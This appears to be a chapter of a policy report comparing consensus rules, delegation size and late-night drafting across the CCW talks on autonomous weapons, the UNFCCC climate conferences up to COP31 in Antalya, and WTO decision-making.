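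The argument is coherent and stronger than its critics sometimes allow. If a commander uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, the attack is already unlawful. But the argument does not explain every objection. A government that believes existing law requires weapons with foreseeable effects could have accepted a clause on predictability as a restatement of that law. Its real concern may be that the agreed language would later be applied beyond its original purpose in courts, export rules or a treaty. Türkiye's reservation about the word "must" shows that at least one government had this concern.

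Supporters of a treaty reacted harshly to the November mandate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement". Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay put civilians at risk. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the result "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Løvold concluded that states serious about the issue would have to look elsewhere. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged Norway before the conference to prepare a parallel process.

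There is also a reasonable case for the mandate, because it asks for more than the earlier ones did. In 2021 the parties asked the GGE to consider "possible measures", and in 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument". *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in 2026 they asked for the instrument itself, and that talks will continue until 2028. The states that wanted a treaty also kept a forum that includes the main military powers. But each step took two or three years, and any party can still block the next one, including the step that would make the instrument binding.

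## Delegation size in disarmament talks

The Washington Post reported on 26 September 2026 that the United States and Russia had brought larger teams than other states to the GGE's final night of talks that month, and that smaller delegations could not keep up. If that is right, more staff might have saved some of the clauses that disappeared. The CCW's attendance lists, and research on who takes part in disarmament meetings, allow a partial check.

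### The claim about ten lawyers

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, quotes a newspaper report that Washington and Moscow each had an "army of about 10 lawyers", or "nearly twice the diplomatic presence of other delegations", and that their changes came so fast that smaller delegations were "left dizzied". The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, but it stated the number as fact without naming a source. In about 15 hours, the two delegations got several clauses removed, including one that would have required a person to review targets identified by an AI system.

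The Indian news agency IANS summarised the same report differently in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), writing that the two countries had nearly twice as many legal experts as "many other countries". IANS counts only lawyers on both sides, while the quoted sentence compares lawyers with whole delegations. The quoted sentence is easier to believe because few governments are likely to have sent five lawyers. The newspaper may also have used "lawyers" loosely for a mixed team of ten. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that diplomats, Pentagon representatives and lawyers led the American team.

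By late November, UNODA had posted no list of participants among its documents for the 2026 sessions, so outsiders cannot use them to check the number of delegates. Lists from other CCW meetings at least show what a typical delegation looks like.

### Who registers

UNODA's *List of participants* (2025) gives the name and title of everyone who registered for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025. The table covers the first 55 parties in its alphabetical order, from Albania to Nicaragua.

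| People registered | Number of parties |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 21 |
| 3 or 4 | 21 |
| 5 or 6 | 10 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

The median delegation had three people. The largest were Algeria's with nine, Brazil's with eight and Austria's with seven. A team of ten would have been more than three times the median but only slightly larger than Algeria's. If attendance in September 2026 was similar, "nearly twice" understated the American and Russian advantage over most states.

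However, the annual meeting is a poor guide to attendance at the GGE. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, and governments had little reason to fly in experts. The GGE attracts more experts, at least from some countries. Canada registered four people for the 2025 meeting but at least nine for the 2019 GGE, including a defence scientist and a legal officer (UNODA, 2019). Argentina's numbers hardly differed, with five in 2019 and four in 2025.

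Headcounts also don't show what the delegates do. Denmark and Latvia each registered two people in 2025, one of them an intern. Cameroon registered three, including a counsellor who handles both human rights and disarmament. Germany also registered only two, but they were its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament and the mission's military adviser, a colonel. They were probably better prepared for a debate on autonomous weapons than many delegations of four. Among the 55 parties, only Australia and Israel registered anyone whose title mentions legal work. Many diplomats have law degrees, so the titles understate the legal expertise in the room, but ten lawyers from one government would still be exceptional.

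### Who stays away

Some governments send no delegates. Stop Killer Robots counted 55 countries at the August 2021 GGE session (*Momentum towards a new legal framework*, 2021). The treaty had about 125 parties then, so at least 70 were missing, though the pandemic probably kept some of them away. In November 2025, Chile and Costa Rica, which had both fought for stronger wording in 2018 and 2019, registered nobody for the annual meeting. Their absence mattered little because the meeting had almost nothing to decide, but on the last night of a GGE session it would have removed two of the governments most likely to object.

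An absent party still counts as part of the consensus. When the Dutch foreign minister announced the September 2026 report, he said that 128 states had agreed on it, according to The Express Tribune. That is the total number of parties, including any that were absent.

Poor countries are the most likely to be missing from disarmament talks. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, analysed participation in 13 disarmament forums between 2010 and 2015 and interviewed participants. *Underrepresentation in multilateral forums* describes lower-income countries, some regions and women as "starkly underrepresented" in both attendance and speaking. The project's final report came out in April 2016. Article 36 also campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons, but attendance and speaking records leave little room for bias.

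The group's figures show that the gap exists before a meeting begins. *Patterns in participation* (Minor, 2016) reports that lower-income countries are less likely to belong to weapons treaties and less likely to meet their reporting duties under them. Low-income countries also ratify more slowly on average than high-income ones. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has been an exception since 2003, perhaps because many poor countries had mines in their own soil. If so, absence elsewhere is partly due to a lack of interest as well as money.

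The political scientist Diana Panke has studied how small states cope in the UN General Assembly, most fully in *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* (2013). Each state has one vote there, but small missions often lack the staff and the instructions from home that they need to use this formal equality. Vlcek, citing Panke in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly*, writes that small delegations cannot attend every meeting. He notes that the Assembly's agenda grew from 120 items and sub-items in 1946 to 335 in 2016. A single committee may run three to five negotiations at the same time.

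The GGE is easier to staff because its formal sessions take place one at a time, so one diplomat can follow them all. The strain comes from the other meetings. In the last week of talks in 2026, workshops on the law of armed conflict began at 8:30 each morning from Monday to Thursday, side events filled the lunch breaks, and the Chair held informal consultations in the evenings. A lone delegate could have missed the workshops and side events without harm, but the evening consultations dealt with the paragraphs on human control.

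The CCW's sponsorship programme addresses only part of this. The parties set it up in 2006, and it uses voluntary contributions to help delegates from poorer countries attend, mainly by paying for travel and accommodation. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) includes a report to the parties on the programme. Sponsorship can allow a state to attend when it otherwise could not, or bring a specialist from the capital. It does not help a Geneva-based diplomat who has too many subjects to cover, which seems to be the more common problem. Of the 21 parties with one or two people in the 2025 list, 19 relied entirely on staff of their Geneva missions. Of the other two, the Czech Republic added an arms control official from Prague, and Burundi sent two police generals.

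### Forty amendments in fifteen hours

An example with invented figures shows how much difference staff numbers can make. Suppose that delegations propose 40 amendments in 15 hours, and that one person needs an hour to check an amendment against earlier texts and national instructions. Each delegation must also keep one member in the room listening throughout.

If a delegation has 15 hours to check 40 amendments, and each takes one person an hour, the number it can check depends on how many delegates are free while one listens to the talks. A lone delegate can check amendments only by ceasing to listen. A delegation of two can check 15, leaving 25 unread, and a delegation of three can check 30. Four people can check all 40, and ten can do so in about five hours.

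On these assumptions, going from two people to four matters far more than going from four to ten, unless amendments arrive late. If nine come in the last hour, two people can check one, four can check three, and only the team of ten can check them all. Late amendments therefore favour large delegations even when the total is modest. The number of people a state needs also depends on the forum. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, put a sufficient delegation for climate conferences at around 15.

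The example exaggerates the damage in one respect, because an experienced delegate can see at a glance that most amendments do not affect her government's concerns. The danger comes from changes that look harmless. The September text, for example, seems to have changed "human judgement and control" to "judgement and human control", a change that a delegate can read in a second but needs much longer to evaluate.

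Reading speed matters under consensus because a party can object effectively only if it is present and has understood the change. A delegate who has checked 15 of 40 amendments can in practice veto only those 15. She could object to the others unread, but few governments would want her to hold up a whole report over a sentence she had not studied. She could also ask for more time, but after midnight the Chair and most of the room will be reluctant to grant it.

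A shortage of staff hurts a state more under consensus than under majority voting, because a state that misses an amendment loses the chance to block it rather than one vote among many. Consensus also makes it easier for allies to cover for each other, because one delegate who notices a deletion can object for all of them. Three delegations of two people could divide the 40 amendments and check every one, provided they trusted each other's judgement.

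### How small delegations make up for their size

Governments do cooperate through joint statements. A state with a single diplomat could join the 42-state statement of September 2025 without staffing every discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) described the statement as one of the session's highlights. But a group of that size settles its position in advance. It can hold a simple position, such as a demand for negotiations, but it cannot consult dozens of governments about each wording change proposed on a Friday night.

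The six Latin American governments that kept the word "benefits" out of the 2018 principles had an easier task, because they wanted to exclude a single word that each of them could recognise.

Experience can also make up for a small delegation. Klöck and Castro (2022) examined when smaller and poorer countries in environmental talks use more experienced negotiators, keep the same people over time or add delegates from outside government. The CCW lists contain signs of the same practice, such as an official from Algeria's ministry of higher education who appears in both 2019 and 2025. If an experienced delegate can check an amendment in half an hour and a newcomer needs an hour, two experienced delegates in the example can check 30 amendments instead of 15.

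Outside experts provide some of this legal analysis for free. The ICRC's August 2026 paper went through the draft provision by provision, and a ministry with no weapons lawyer could use it as a brief. But according to IANS, civil society observers were excluded from the closed talks on the last day. Small delegations lost this help when the text was changing fastest, while large ones still had their own lawyers.

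A small state can also gain influence by taking the chair. *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations*, published in The Round Table, gives Fiji's presidency of the 2017 climate conference as its example. In the CCW, North Macedonia's Chair put "human control" in the 2019 drafts but could not keep it there. A Chair has to remain neutral and needs states to adopt a report, so the post gives a small state more influence over early drafts than over the final text.

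### Staff, power and interest

Large delegations may succeed for reasons other than their size. The United States and Russia have large armed forces, weapons programmes to protect and a long record of refusing binding rules. Either could have blocked the September report with one delegate. India, which critics also name among the habitual blockers, registered a single adviser for the November 2025 meeting, and that adviser had the same power to object as Algeria's nine.

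*How Many at the Table* points out that studies usually treat delegation size as a measure of what a state can afford, but that some governments enlarge their delegations on purpose. Emerging powers have done so in UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, and small island states have done so in climate talks because their vital interests are at stake. A small delegation at the CCW may therefore belong to a government that cares little about autonomous weapons and would not have defended the lost clauses even with ten delegates.

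Two cases from September suggest that more staff would not have been enough. Armenia received the revised draft on the Thursday morning and responded the same day. According to the United Nations transcript, it welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability and hoped that the group would preserve them, but regretted that the text omitted the transfer of autonomous weapons. The adopted report contains neither the safeguards nor any mention of transfer. Brazil, which also spoke against further weakening of the text, had registered eight people for the 2025 meeting, four of them military officers. If it brought a similar team in September, it had enough people to notice the deletions before it joined the consensus.

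Staffing could still have mattered for smaller changes and for delegations that never spoke. The first 13 delegations on the Chair's speaking list that Thursday included Brazil from Latin America and none from Africa. Delegations that did not speak may have agreed, may not have finished reading or may have been absent.

A better test would follow the same state across several sessions while its policy stayed constant, and compare what it defended when it sent one delegate with what it defended when it sent three. Cases where a state newly received sponsorship money would be especially useful, because the money changes a delegation's size without changing the government's interests. Nobody appears to have done such a study for the CCW. The participant lists show how many people registered, but not who was still in the room at midnight, which a researcher would also need to know.

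## Climate talks under the UNFCCC

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is a 1992 treaty under which nearly 200 parties negotiate over cutting greenhouse gas emissions, adapting to a warmer climate and paying for both. They meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), which usually runs late and ends in a consensus decision. The parties use consensus because they never agreed on how to vote.

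### A voting rule that never took effect

The treaty required the first conference, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt rules of procedure, including rules for taking decisions. The draft had two versions of rule 42, one allowing a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort and the other keeping consensus for almost everything. Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia refused the first version, and the parties have never agreed on the rule. Every conference since then has applied the draft rules without rule 42.

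No rule in force defines consensus, so the president of each conference has to judge whether it exists. The judgement takes effect when the gavel comes down.

In Copenhagen in 2009, about half a dozen governments, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, objected to an accord that a group of leaders had drafted, so the conference only "took note" of it instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to a package that contained much of the accord's substance. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and gave no single delegation a veto. She put Bolivia's objection on the record and adopted the package, to loud applause. Bolivia said it would go to the International Court of Justice but never brought a case.

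At the 2012 talks in Doha, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine opposed limits on the surplus emission allowances they could carry into the next period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emission cuts. The conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, gavelled the decisions through in quick succession while Russia was trying to object.

The three governments retaliated at the next mid-year session, in Bonn in June 2013. They asked one of the two standing bodies that prepare COP decisions to add an agenda item on how the parties take decisions. Most developing countries refused to add it, the three refused to adopt an agenda without it, and the body did no substantive work for two weeks. Overruling the veto had saved the Kyoto decisions, but the parties lost half of their next working session as a result. That November the COP put the subject on its own agenda, where it has stayed.

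Presidents have continued to use the gavel in this way. In Baku in 2024, the president adopted a new finance goal before India could speak, and India's later protest did not undo it. In Belém in 2025, Panama, Uruguay and several others raised their flags before the president, André Corrêa do Lago of Brazil, adopted a decision on climate adaptation. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), he suspended the plenary for over an hour and then said he regretted not having known about their points of order. The secretariat confirmed that the decision stood.

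A veto in the climate talks is thus weaker than the formal rules suggest. Its strength depends on how willing the president is to overrule objectors, how many countries object and whether anybody notices them in time. The objecting country's power also matters, and the United States was accommodated in Paris in a way that Bolivia had not been under Espinosa. Just before the adoption of the Paris Agreement in 2015, the United States found that the final text said developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide emission targets. Earlier drafts had said "should", and a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval. A secretariat official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the president adopted the text.

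### Overtime and the delegates who leave

| Conference | Scheduled end | Actual end | What the extra time produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durban, 2011 | Friday | Sunday morning, about 36 hours late | The mandate that led to the Paris Agreement |
| Madrid, 2019 | Friday | Sunday afternoon, about 44 hours late | No agreement on carbon market rules |
| Glasgow, 2021 | Friday | Late Saturday evening | A promise to phase down some coal power |
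| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Friday | Sunday morning | A fund for climate damage in poor countries |
| Dubai, 2023 | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels" |
| Baku, 2024 | Friday | Before dawn on Sunday | A finance goal of $300 billion a year |
| Belém, 2025 | Friday | Saturday night, 27 hours late | A political deal without fossil fuels |
| Antalya, 2026 | Friday | Sunday evening, nearly 50 hours late | No overarching deal |

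The Belém figure comes from Devex's *What moved, what stalled, and what's next after COP30*, and the Antalya figure from Das (2026), *It's a shame*. The two longest overruns on the list produced the least. The hardest disputes take longest, so this does not prove that extra time is useless. Talks also run over so regularly that experienced delegations must plan for it.

Durban shows that late-night talks can produce agreement. Early on the Sunday, the European Union and India were still arguing over whether the next agreement had to be legally binding. The president, Maite Nkoana-Mashabane of South Africa, sent them to settle it in a huddle on the conference floor, in front of the other delegations. They agreed on a mandate for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force". Like the CCW's "instrument" of November 2026, the phrase let each side expect the outcome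 it wanted. The Durban mandate was firmer because every option had some legal force and the parties set themselves a deadline of 2015, which they met in Paris.

The Madrid talks ran 44 hours over schedule without resolving whether countries could use old emission credits. Australia, Brazil and others disagreed on this with the EU and many vulnerable states. The parties deferred the rules and agreed on them in Glasgow two years later.

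There is little information about who left early, because the climate lists, like the CCW's, record only registration. In both Durban and Madrid, observers described delegates from poorer countries leaving to catch flights they could not afford to change. At the Madrid closing plenary, Kevin Conrad of Papua New Guinea said that about 90 per cent of participants had taken no part in the last day of talks. His complaint was mainly about closed-door meetings, but delegates who are kept out of the room are no better able to defend wording than those who have gone home.

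The draft rules limit this kind of attrition because the COP can take a decision only when two thirds of the parties are present. With 198 parties, the quorum is 132, so the COP can still take decisions after 66 parties have left. At the UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, so many delegates left for the airport that the meeting lost its quorum and the president had to suspend it. The parties finished their work in Rome the following February. Losing a quorum delays a decision, which benefits parties that would rather not have one.

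### What the delegation studies measure

*Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (Schroeder, Boykoff and Spiers, 2012) used official participant lists to trace how national delegations had changed since 1995. Governments sent about 760 delegates to the first conference and about 10,600 to Copenhagen in 2009. The growth was uneven, so the gap between the largest and the smallest delegations widened.

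Governments also give badges to business people, campaigners, students and officials who never enter a negotiating room, and Brazil registered about 3,000 people for Dubai in 2023. A delegation of 3,000 probably has no more influence on the text than one of 500, but a delegation of fifteen may have much more than one of three. Carbon Brief's *COP31 draft text update 12 November* (2026) counted 11 postponed items and 92 live ones on the fourth day in Antalya, 44 with a draft text and 48 without. Three negotiators would each have to follow about 31 live items, while fifteen would each have to follow about six.

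*Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations* (Weiler 2012) gets closer to measuring influence by comparing the outcome on each issue with what each state had wanted. But a state with a middle position will score well even if it sends nobody, because other governments will meet near the middle anyway, and a state with an extreme position can score badly even if it moves the outcome a long way towards that position. Delegation size also rises with wealth and emissions, both of which give a government influence by other means.

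*Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?* (Kaya and Schofield, 2020) seeks to explain delegation size rather than its effects. Other researchers have coded the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's daily reports, which record who spoke in open sessions and who supported whom. These data can show whether larger delegations speak more often, but they do not cover the closed meetings where much of the final text is negotiated.

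None of this work appears to connect the size of a delegation to whether a particular phrase survived. Climate scholars have much better attendance data than anyone has for the CCW, but hardly more evidence about how attendance affects the wording.

### Two weeks in Antalya

COP31 opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 9 November 2026, one week before the CCW's Review Conference. Türkiye's environment minister, Murat Kurum, was president, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations.

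The main dispute was over a cover decision, a broad political statement that recent presidencies have added to the decisions on the formal agenda. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, explains that these statements carry less political and legal weight than the agenda items and have no monitoring mechanism. A COP can finish without one, but presidencies like them because they give a conference a headline, and both ministers had staked their reputations on this one.

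The parties were far apart before they arrived in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reported that the June session had ended without agreement on larger emission cuts or on funding for adaptation. Carbon Brief's later reports from Antalya allow a fairly exact comparison of the drafts.

The presidency issued its first draft on Monday 16 November. It ran to 144 paragraphs and came with a note that it was "not intended to reflect consensus", according to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026). Like an early rolling text, it listed what the parties had asked for. The official version, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), put expected warming at around 2.6 °C if countries fully implement their national plans. Paragraph 66 called for "accelerated action to phase out fossil fuels", according to *History*, an account by the Kenyan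 campaign group Power Shift Africa.

The second draft of the COP31 cover decision came out on Thursday 19 November with 80 paragraphs. Carbon Brief's *Second draft ‘cover decision’ at COP31* (2026) reported that it did not mention fossil fuels and no longer included the proposed goal of $120 billion for adaptation. According to allAfrica's *How Did the COP31 Climate Agreement Fall Apart* (2026), an analysis by Jacqueline Peel and Kathryn Bowen, the presidency had offered silence on fossil fuels in return for support for electrification. The offer seemed to satisfy Saudi Arabia, but the EU and several vulnerable states rejected it.

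On Friday, the last scheduled day, the plenary broke up around midnight without an outcome text. Kurum told delegates that "very little distance remains", according to Xinhua's *COP31 closing session concludes, outcome document expected over weekend* (2026). The presidency promised a new text by Saturday morning, but delegations did not get it until early Sunday. By then, they had gone about two and a half days without a new draft of the conference's most disputed document.

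The final version referred indirectly to fossil fuels by recalling the 2023 Dubai agreement "in its entirety" in the preamble. A reader would have to look up that agreement to find the words about transitioning away from fossil fuels. Goodfellow (2026), in *A billion tonnes of carbon capture made the draft*, points out that the operative part set a quantity and a deadline for carbon capture, which oil producers favour. Goodfellow campaigns for majority voting at the climate talks, but his comparison rests on the published texts.

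In Sunday's plenary, the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize refused the text. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, said it would not endorse a decision that did "not even mention fossil fuels", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). Ghana, for the African Group, and India, for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, were willing to accept the text despite its weakness on finance. Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026) quotes Kurum as telling the hall, "I understand that there is no agreement on this text," but Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026) reports that a vice-president from Azerbaijan was in the chair when the decision fell. Whoever was presiding was not going to declare consensus after the EU and six other governments had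 objected on the record.

According to *The Pacific COP that wasn’t* (Goodfellow, 2026), the conference closed at 7:33 pm on Sunday 22 November. It was the longest COP ever held. The parties did adopt other decisions, including one on a mechanism to support workers and communities as economies move away from fossil fuels.

### Who or what sank the cover decision?

Third World Network, a Malaysia-based organisation that follows the talks from the viewpoint of developing countries, blames the EU for the collapse of the COP 31 pact. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. By their account, an EU minister pressed a developing country in a "threatening tone", and the EU claimed that 130 countries wanted the text to include a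 roadmap for the transition. They counter that the groups opposed to this included more than 100 developing countries.

The two figures cannot both be right, because they add up to more than 230 countries and there are only 198 parties. At least 32 parties must have been counted on both sides, probably because groups were speaking for members who disagreed with them. A negotiator from one such group reportedly warned the presidency not to assume that the whole group wanted the roadmap just because some members had come to the meeting with the EU. Most of this account comes from unnamed people who were there, nearly all of whom seem to have been on one side of the argument.

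Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) gives a less partisan account. It names the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable nations as the parties that rejected the text, and reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on who was responsible.

The consensus rule makes it hard to blame either side alone for the disagreement. Bowen told Australian television afterwards that Saudi Arabia had said "these words must be out" while the EU and others insisted on keeping them. Saudi Arabia would have vetoed a text that included the words, and the other side vetoed one that left them out. Blaming only the EU means treating the version without fossil fuels as the natural starting point, although the parties had agreed on the words three years earlier. But blaming only Saudi Arabia ignores the EU's position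 on finance. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had declared new finance "dead in the water" before the conference began, which left the EU with little to offer the countries whose support it needed. Meena Raman of Third World Network, quoted by Carbon Brief, called the EU's position hypocritical for that reason.

Chatterjee and Kung also describe a delay that neither veto explains. Late on Saturday, negotiators from the African Group, the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries were still asking the presidency to release its texts. Several groups said nobody had consulted them since Thursday, and many delegations were already leaving. The presidency opened the plenary on Sunday afternoon partly because it feared losing its quorum. Power Shift Africa, which is also critical of the EU, confirms that text was missing but not the conversations Chatterjee and Kung report.

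The usual signs suggest that a veto removed the fossil fuel wording. It disappeared on Thursday afternoon, before any overtime, and the objection to it was old and well known. Saudi Arabia had accepted similar wording in Dubai, so its true limit may have been less strict than it claimed, but it did so as part of a larger bargain.

The weekend provides weaker evidence of attrition than the length of the conference suggests. Four small or vulnerable states were still there on Sunday to refuse the deal, the regional groups still had people to speak for them, and two nights of overtime had not softened anyone's position. Panama had announced its objection in a letter before the plenary and the EU had delivered its own on Saturday evening, so these governments, unlike the sleep-deprived players who turned down unequal offers, had already made up their minds.

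The presidency may have expected the EU to give way, because in Belém a year before the EU had made a similar demand and then accepted a text that did not mention fossil fuels. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 Talks Elude Consensus on Fossil Fuels, Deforestation* reports that the Brazilian presidency promised to write a roadmap on its own authority instead. Once a government has backed down, others are less likely to believe its next threat, and they can learn that the threat is real only when time runs out.

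Farhana Yamin, a climate lawyer who has advised the Marshall Islands, told Carbon Brief that this was the first time the more ambitious states had actively rejected the lowest common denominator. They risked little by rejecting the text, because the Dubai wording remained in force, the Paris Agreement was untouched, and the other decisions went through separately. More than 75 countries had also already signed the electrification pledge outside the formal talks. Carbon Brief also quotes Catherine Abreu of the International Climate Politics Hub, who argued that rejecting the text was the only way to protect goals the parties had already agreed.

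### The item on decision-making

Several governments wanted the Antalya conference to address the consensus rule itself. At an online meeting of heads of delegation in March, some had stressed the importance of reflecting on how the parties take decisions, according to the UNFCCC's *Co-Chairs Summary* (2026). In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico had proposed amending the treaty so that the parties could vote as a last resort. The Antalya conference put that proposal on hold on its opening day (Goodfellow, *The COP we need*, 2026). Tuvalu asked the parties to examine voting options for when talks deadlock.

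Panama demanded decisions by simple majority when consensus fails, and threatened to use its veto against any decision that left the present rules unchanged. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, wanted to stop a small group of states from blocking progress for everyone else. Two days later, Vanuatu was among the small group that blocked the cover decision. A state can reasonably use a rule while trying to change it, but this does show why reform is hard, since each government can imagine a vote that it would lose.

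The parties also failed to agree on the separate agenda item about decision-making, which goes back to Russia's complaint over Doha. They applied draft rule 16, under which unfinished business "shall be included automatically in the agenda of the next ordinary session", so the item will come up again in Ethiopia in 2027.

### Which lessons apply to the CCW

The climate precedents suggest that a CCW President could, at least once, declare a consensus over a lone objector. The CCW's rules don't define consensus either. But Bolivia was one small country, and the objectors in November 2026 were Russia and the United States. The Bonn session of 2013 also gives an idea of the consequences. The CCW needs consensus for its agendas too, and Russia had blocked two of them that same month over a smaller grievance than being overruled.

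Having other issues to trade makes a larger difference. In the earlier numerical example, the blocking state would accept nothing stronger than a 2, but it would accept a 5 if the same meeting could offer it an unrelated benefit worth three points. A climate conference with a hundred agenda items can sometimes make such an offer, and the Dubai text placed carbon capture directly after the transition away from fossil fuels. The GGE has one subject, so a Chair who wants Russia to accept a stronger sentence can offer it only a weaker sentence elsewhere. Trading also has limits. At Antalya, the side that wanted the fossil fuel wording had already said it would not make concessions to get it.

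Staff numbers probably matter in the GGE too, but less than in the climate talks, because the GGE does not run dozens of meetings at once. In both processes, a few delegations settle the text in a small room on the last night while the others wait outside without a draft.

The refusal in Antalya would be hard to copy in the CCW. The climate parties who refused kept their treaty, their earlier texts and a full programme of meetings for 2027, but supporters of a treaty in the CCW would have lost the GGE if they had refused. Brazil's ambassador was describing this difference when he said in Geneva that week that states could not leave the table with empty hands.

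Under the UNFCCC, an agenda item returns automatically unless the parties agree to drop it, so a government that dislikes the subject needs everyone else's consent to remove it. In the CCW, by contrast, a single government can end work on a subject by withholding its consent.

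## Trade talks at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees the treaties that govern most world trade, and its 166 members negotiate changes to them in Geneva. In 1995 it replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a looser arrangement from 1947. Unlike the climate parties, WTO members agreed on how to vote, but they have hardly ever done so. Their record is therefore a test of how much a voting rule matters by itself.

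### What Article IX allows

Article IX of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty, continues the GATT practice of deciding by consensus. If members cannot reach consensus, they are supposed to vote, with one vote each. The majority required depends on the decision, and some decisions cannot be put to a vote.

| Decision | What happens if consensus fails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions of the General Council, where all members meet | Majority of votes cast |
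| Admitting a new member | Two thirds of members |
| Official interpretation of a WTO treaty | Three quarters of members |
| Releasing a member from an obligation for a time | Three quarters of members |
| Sending an amendment to members for acceptance | Two thirds of members |
| Changing the consensus rule | The change takes effect only when every member accepts it |
| Adding an agreement among some members to the WTO's rules | No vote |
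| Appointing judges to hear appeals in trade disputes | No vote |

Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, identifies the 1995 decision to admit Ecuador as one of the WTO's rare votes. That November, members agreed to seek consensus on admissions and waivers before voting on them. Their statement left the right to vote intact, much like the one the CCW's President read out in 2001, but it confirmed that members did not expect to use that right.

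A footnote to Article IX defines consensus more exactly than either the CCW or the climate convention does. Consensus exists if no member "present at the meeting when the decision is taken" formally objects, so an absent member counts as consenting. The quorum is a simple majority, which means 84 governments could take a decision on behalf of all 166. A new treaty binds only the members that accept it, but a member that misses the meeting still loses its say over the wording.

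A host country that controls visas has some control over which delegates can attend talks and object. Cameroon hosted the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026. According to the *Statement on Visa Exemption* (2026) by Taiwan's delegation to the WTO, Cameroon issued papers that gave the delegates' nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China". The delegation had been asking for a meeting about logistics since November 2024, but its ambassador first met Cameroon's on 5 March, about three weeks before the conference.

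### The green room

Since 166 delegations can hardly draft a text together, the director-general or a conference chair often invites 20 to 40 of them to agree on one first. Diplomats call this a "green room" meeting, after the director-general's conference room in Geneva, even when it is held elsewhere. The other delegations can still veto the text, but by the time they see it, the largest economies have usually accepted it and the conference may have only hours left.

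At the Seattle conference in 1999, the excluded delegations still threatened to veto the outcome. African ministers complained that the process was marginalising them and announced that they would not join a consensus on its results. Latin American and Caribbean governments made a similar threat. The conference ended without a declaration, but the threats were only one cause, because the United States and the European Union were also far apart on agriculture.

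The next conference, in Doha in 2001, ran a day over and ended with about 36 hours of nearly continuous negotiation. It launched the Doha Round, a broad set of talks that members have never completed. *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), published by the campaign group Focus on the Global South, describes informal caucuses that took the real decisions and accuses strong members of using threats and bribery to get their way. India won an important concession on the last day, although these conditions should have favoured attrition. It opposed negotiations on investment, competition, government procurement and customs procedures. The Qatari chair stated that talks on these subjects could begin only after a decision by "explicit consensus", which India took to mean that any member had the right to block them.

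Developing countries then asked for written rules on how to prepare and run ministerial conferences. Raghavan reported in *Doha-style democracy for WTO at Cancun?* that members were still divided in July 2002 over whether the process should be more predictable or stay "flexible". At the Cancún conference in September 2003, the chair, Luis Ernesto Derbez of Mexico, held a green room meeting on the same four subjects. When African and other developing countries refused to negotiate on them, he closed the conference on its scheduled final day instead of going into overtime. In 2004 members dropped all the subjects except customs procedures.

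Green room membership has changed since then. Under the GATT, many members had seen coalitions of developing countries as a threat to the trading system. Patel (2007) found that members and the WTO's staff had deliberately begun to include coalitions in building consensus. A coalition's coordinator can sit in the room and report back to the others. At the 2008 talks in Geneva, the inner group was the United States, the European Union, Japan, Australia, Brazil, India and China. They failed to agree, mainly because India and the United States disagreed over how far poor countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers. Including more of the likely objectors made the meeting more representative, but it also let them block a deal at that stage.

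### Steinberg's argument, and India

Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, proposes a reason why powerful states accepted consensus in trade talks rather than insisting on weighted voting, as they have at the International Monetary Fund. He argues that members launch rounds of talks by following the rules, so every government has to expect some gain. They close rounds, when the binding law is made, through bargaining that favors members with large markets. This market power let the United States and the European Community dominate the agenda. Consensus helped them because weaker members revealed what they could accept, and the formal equality of members made the results look legitimate. Steinberg calls this "organized hypocrisy".

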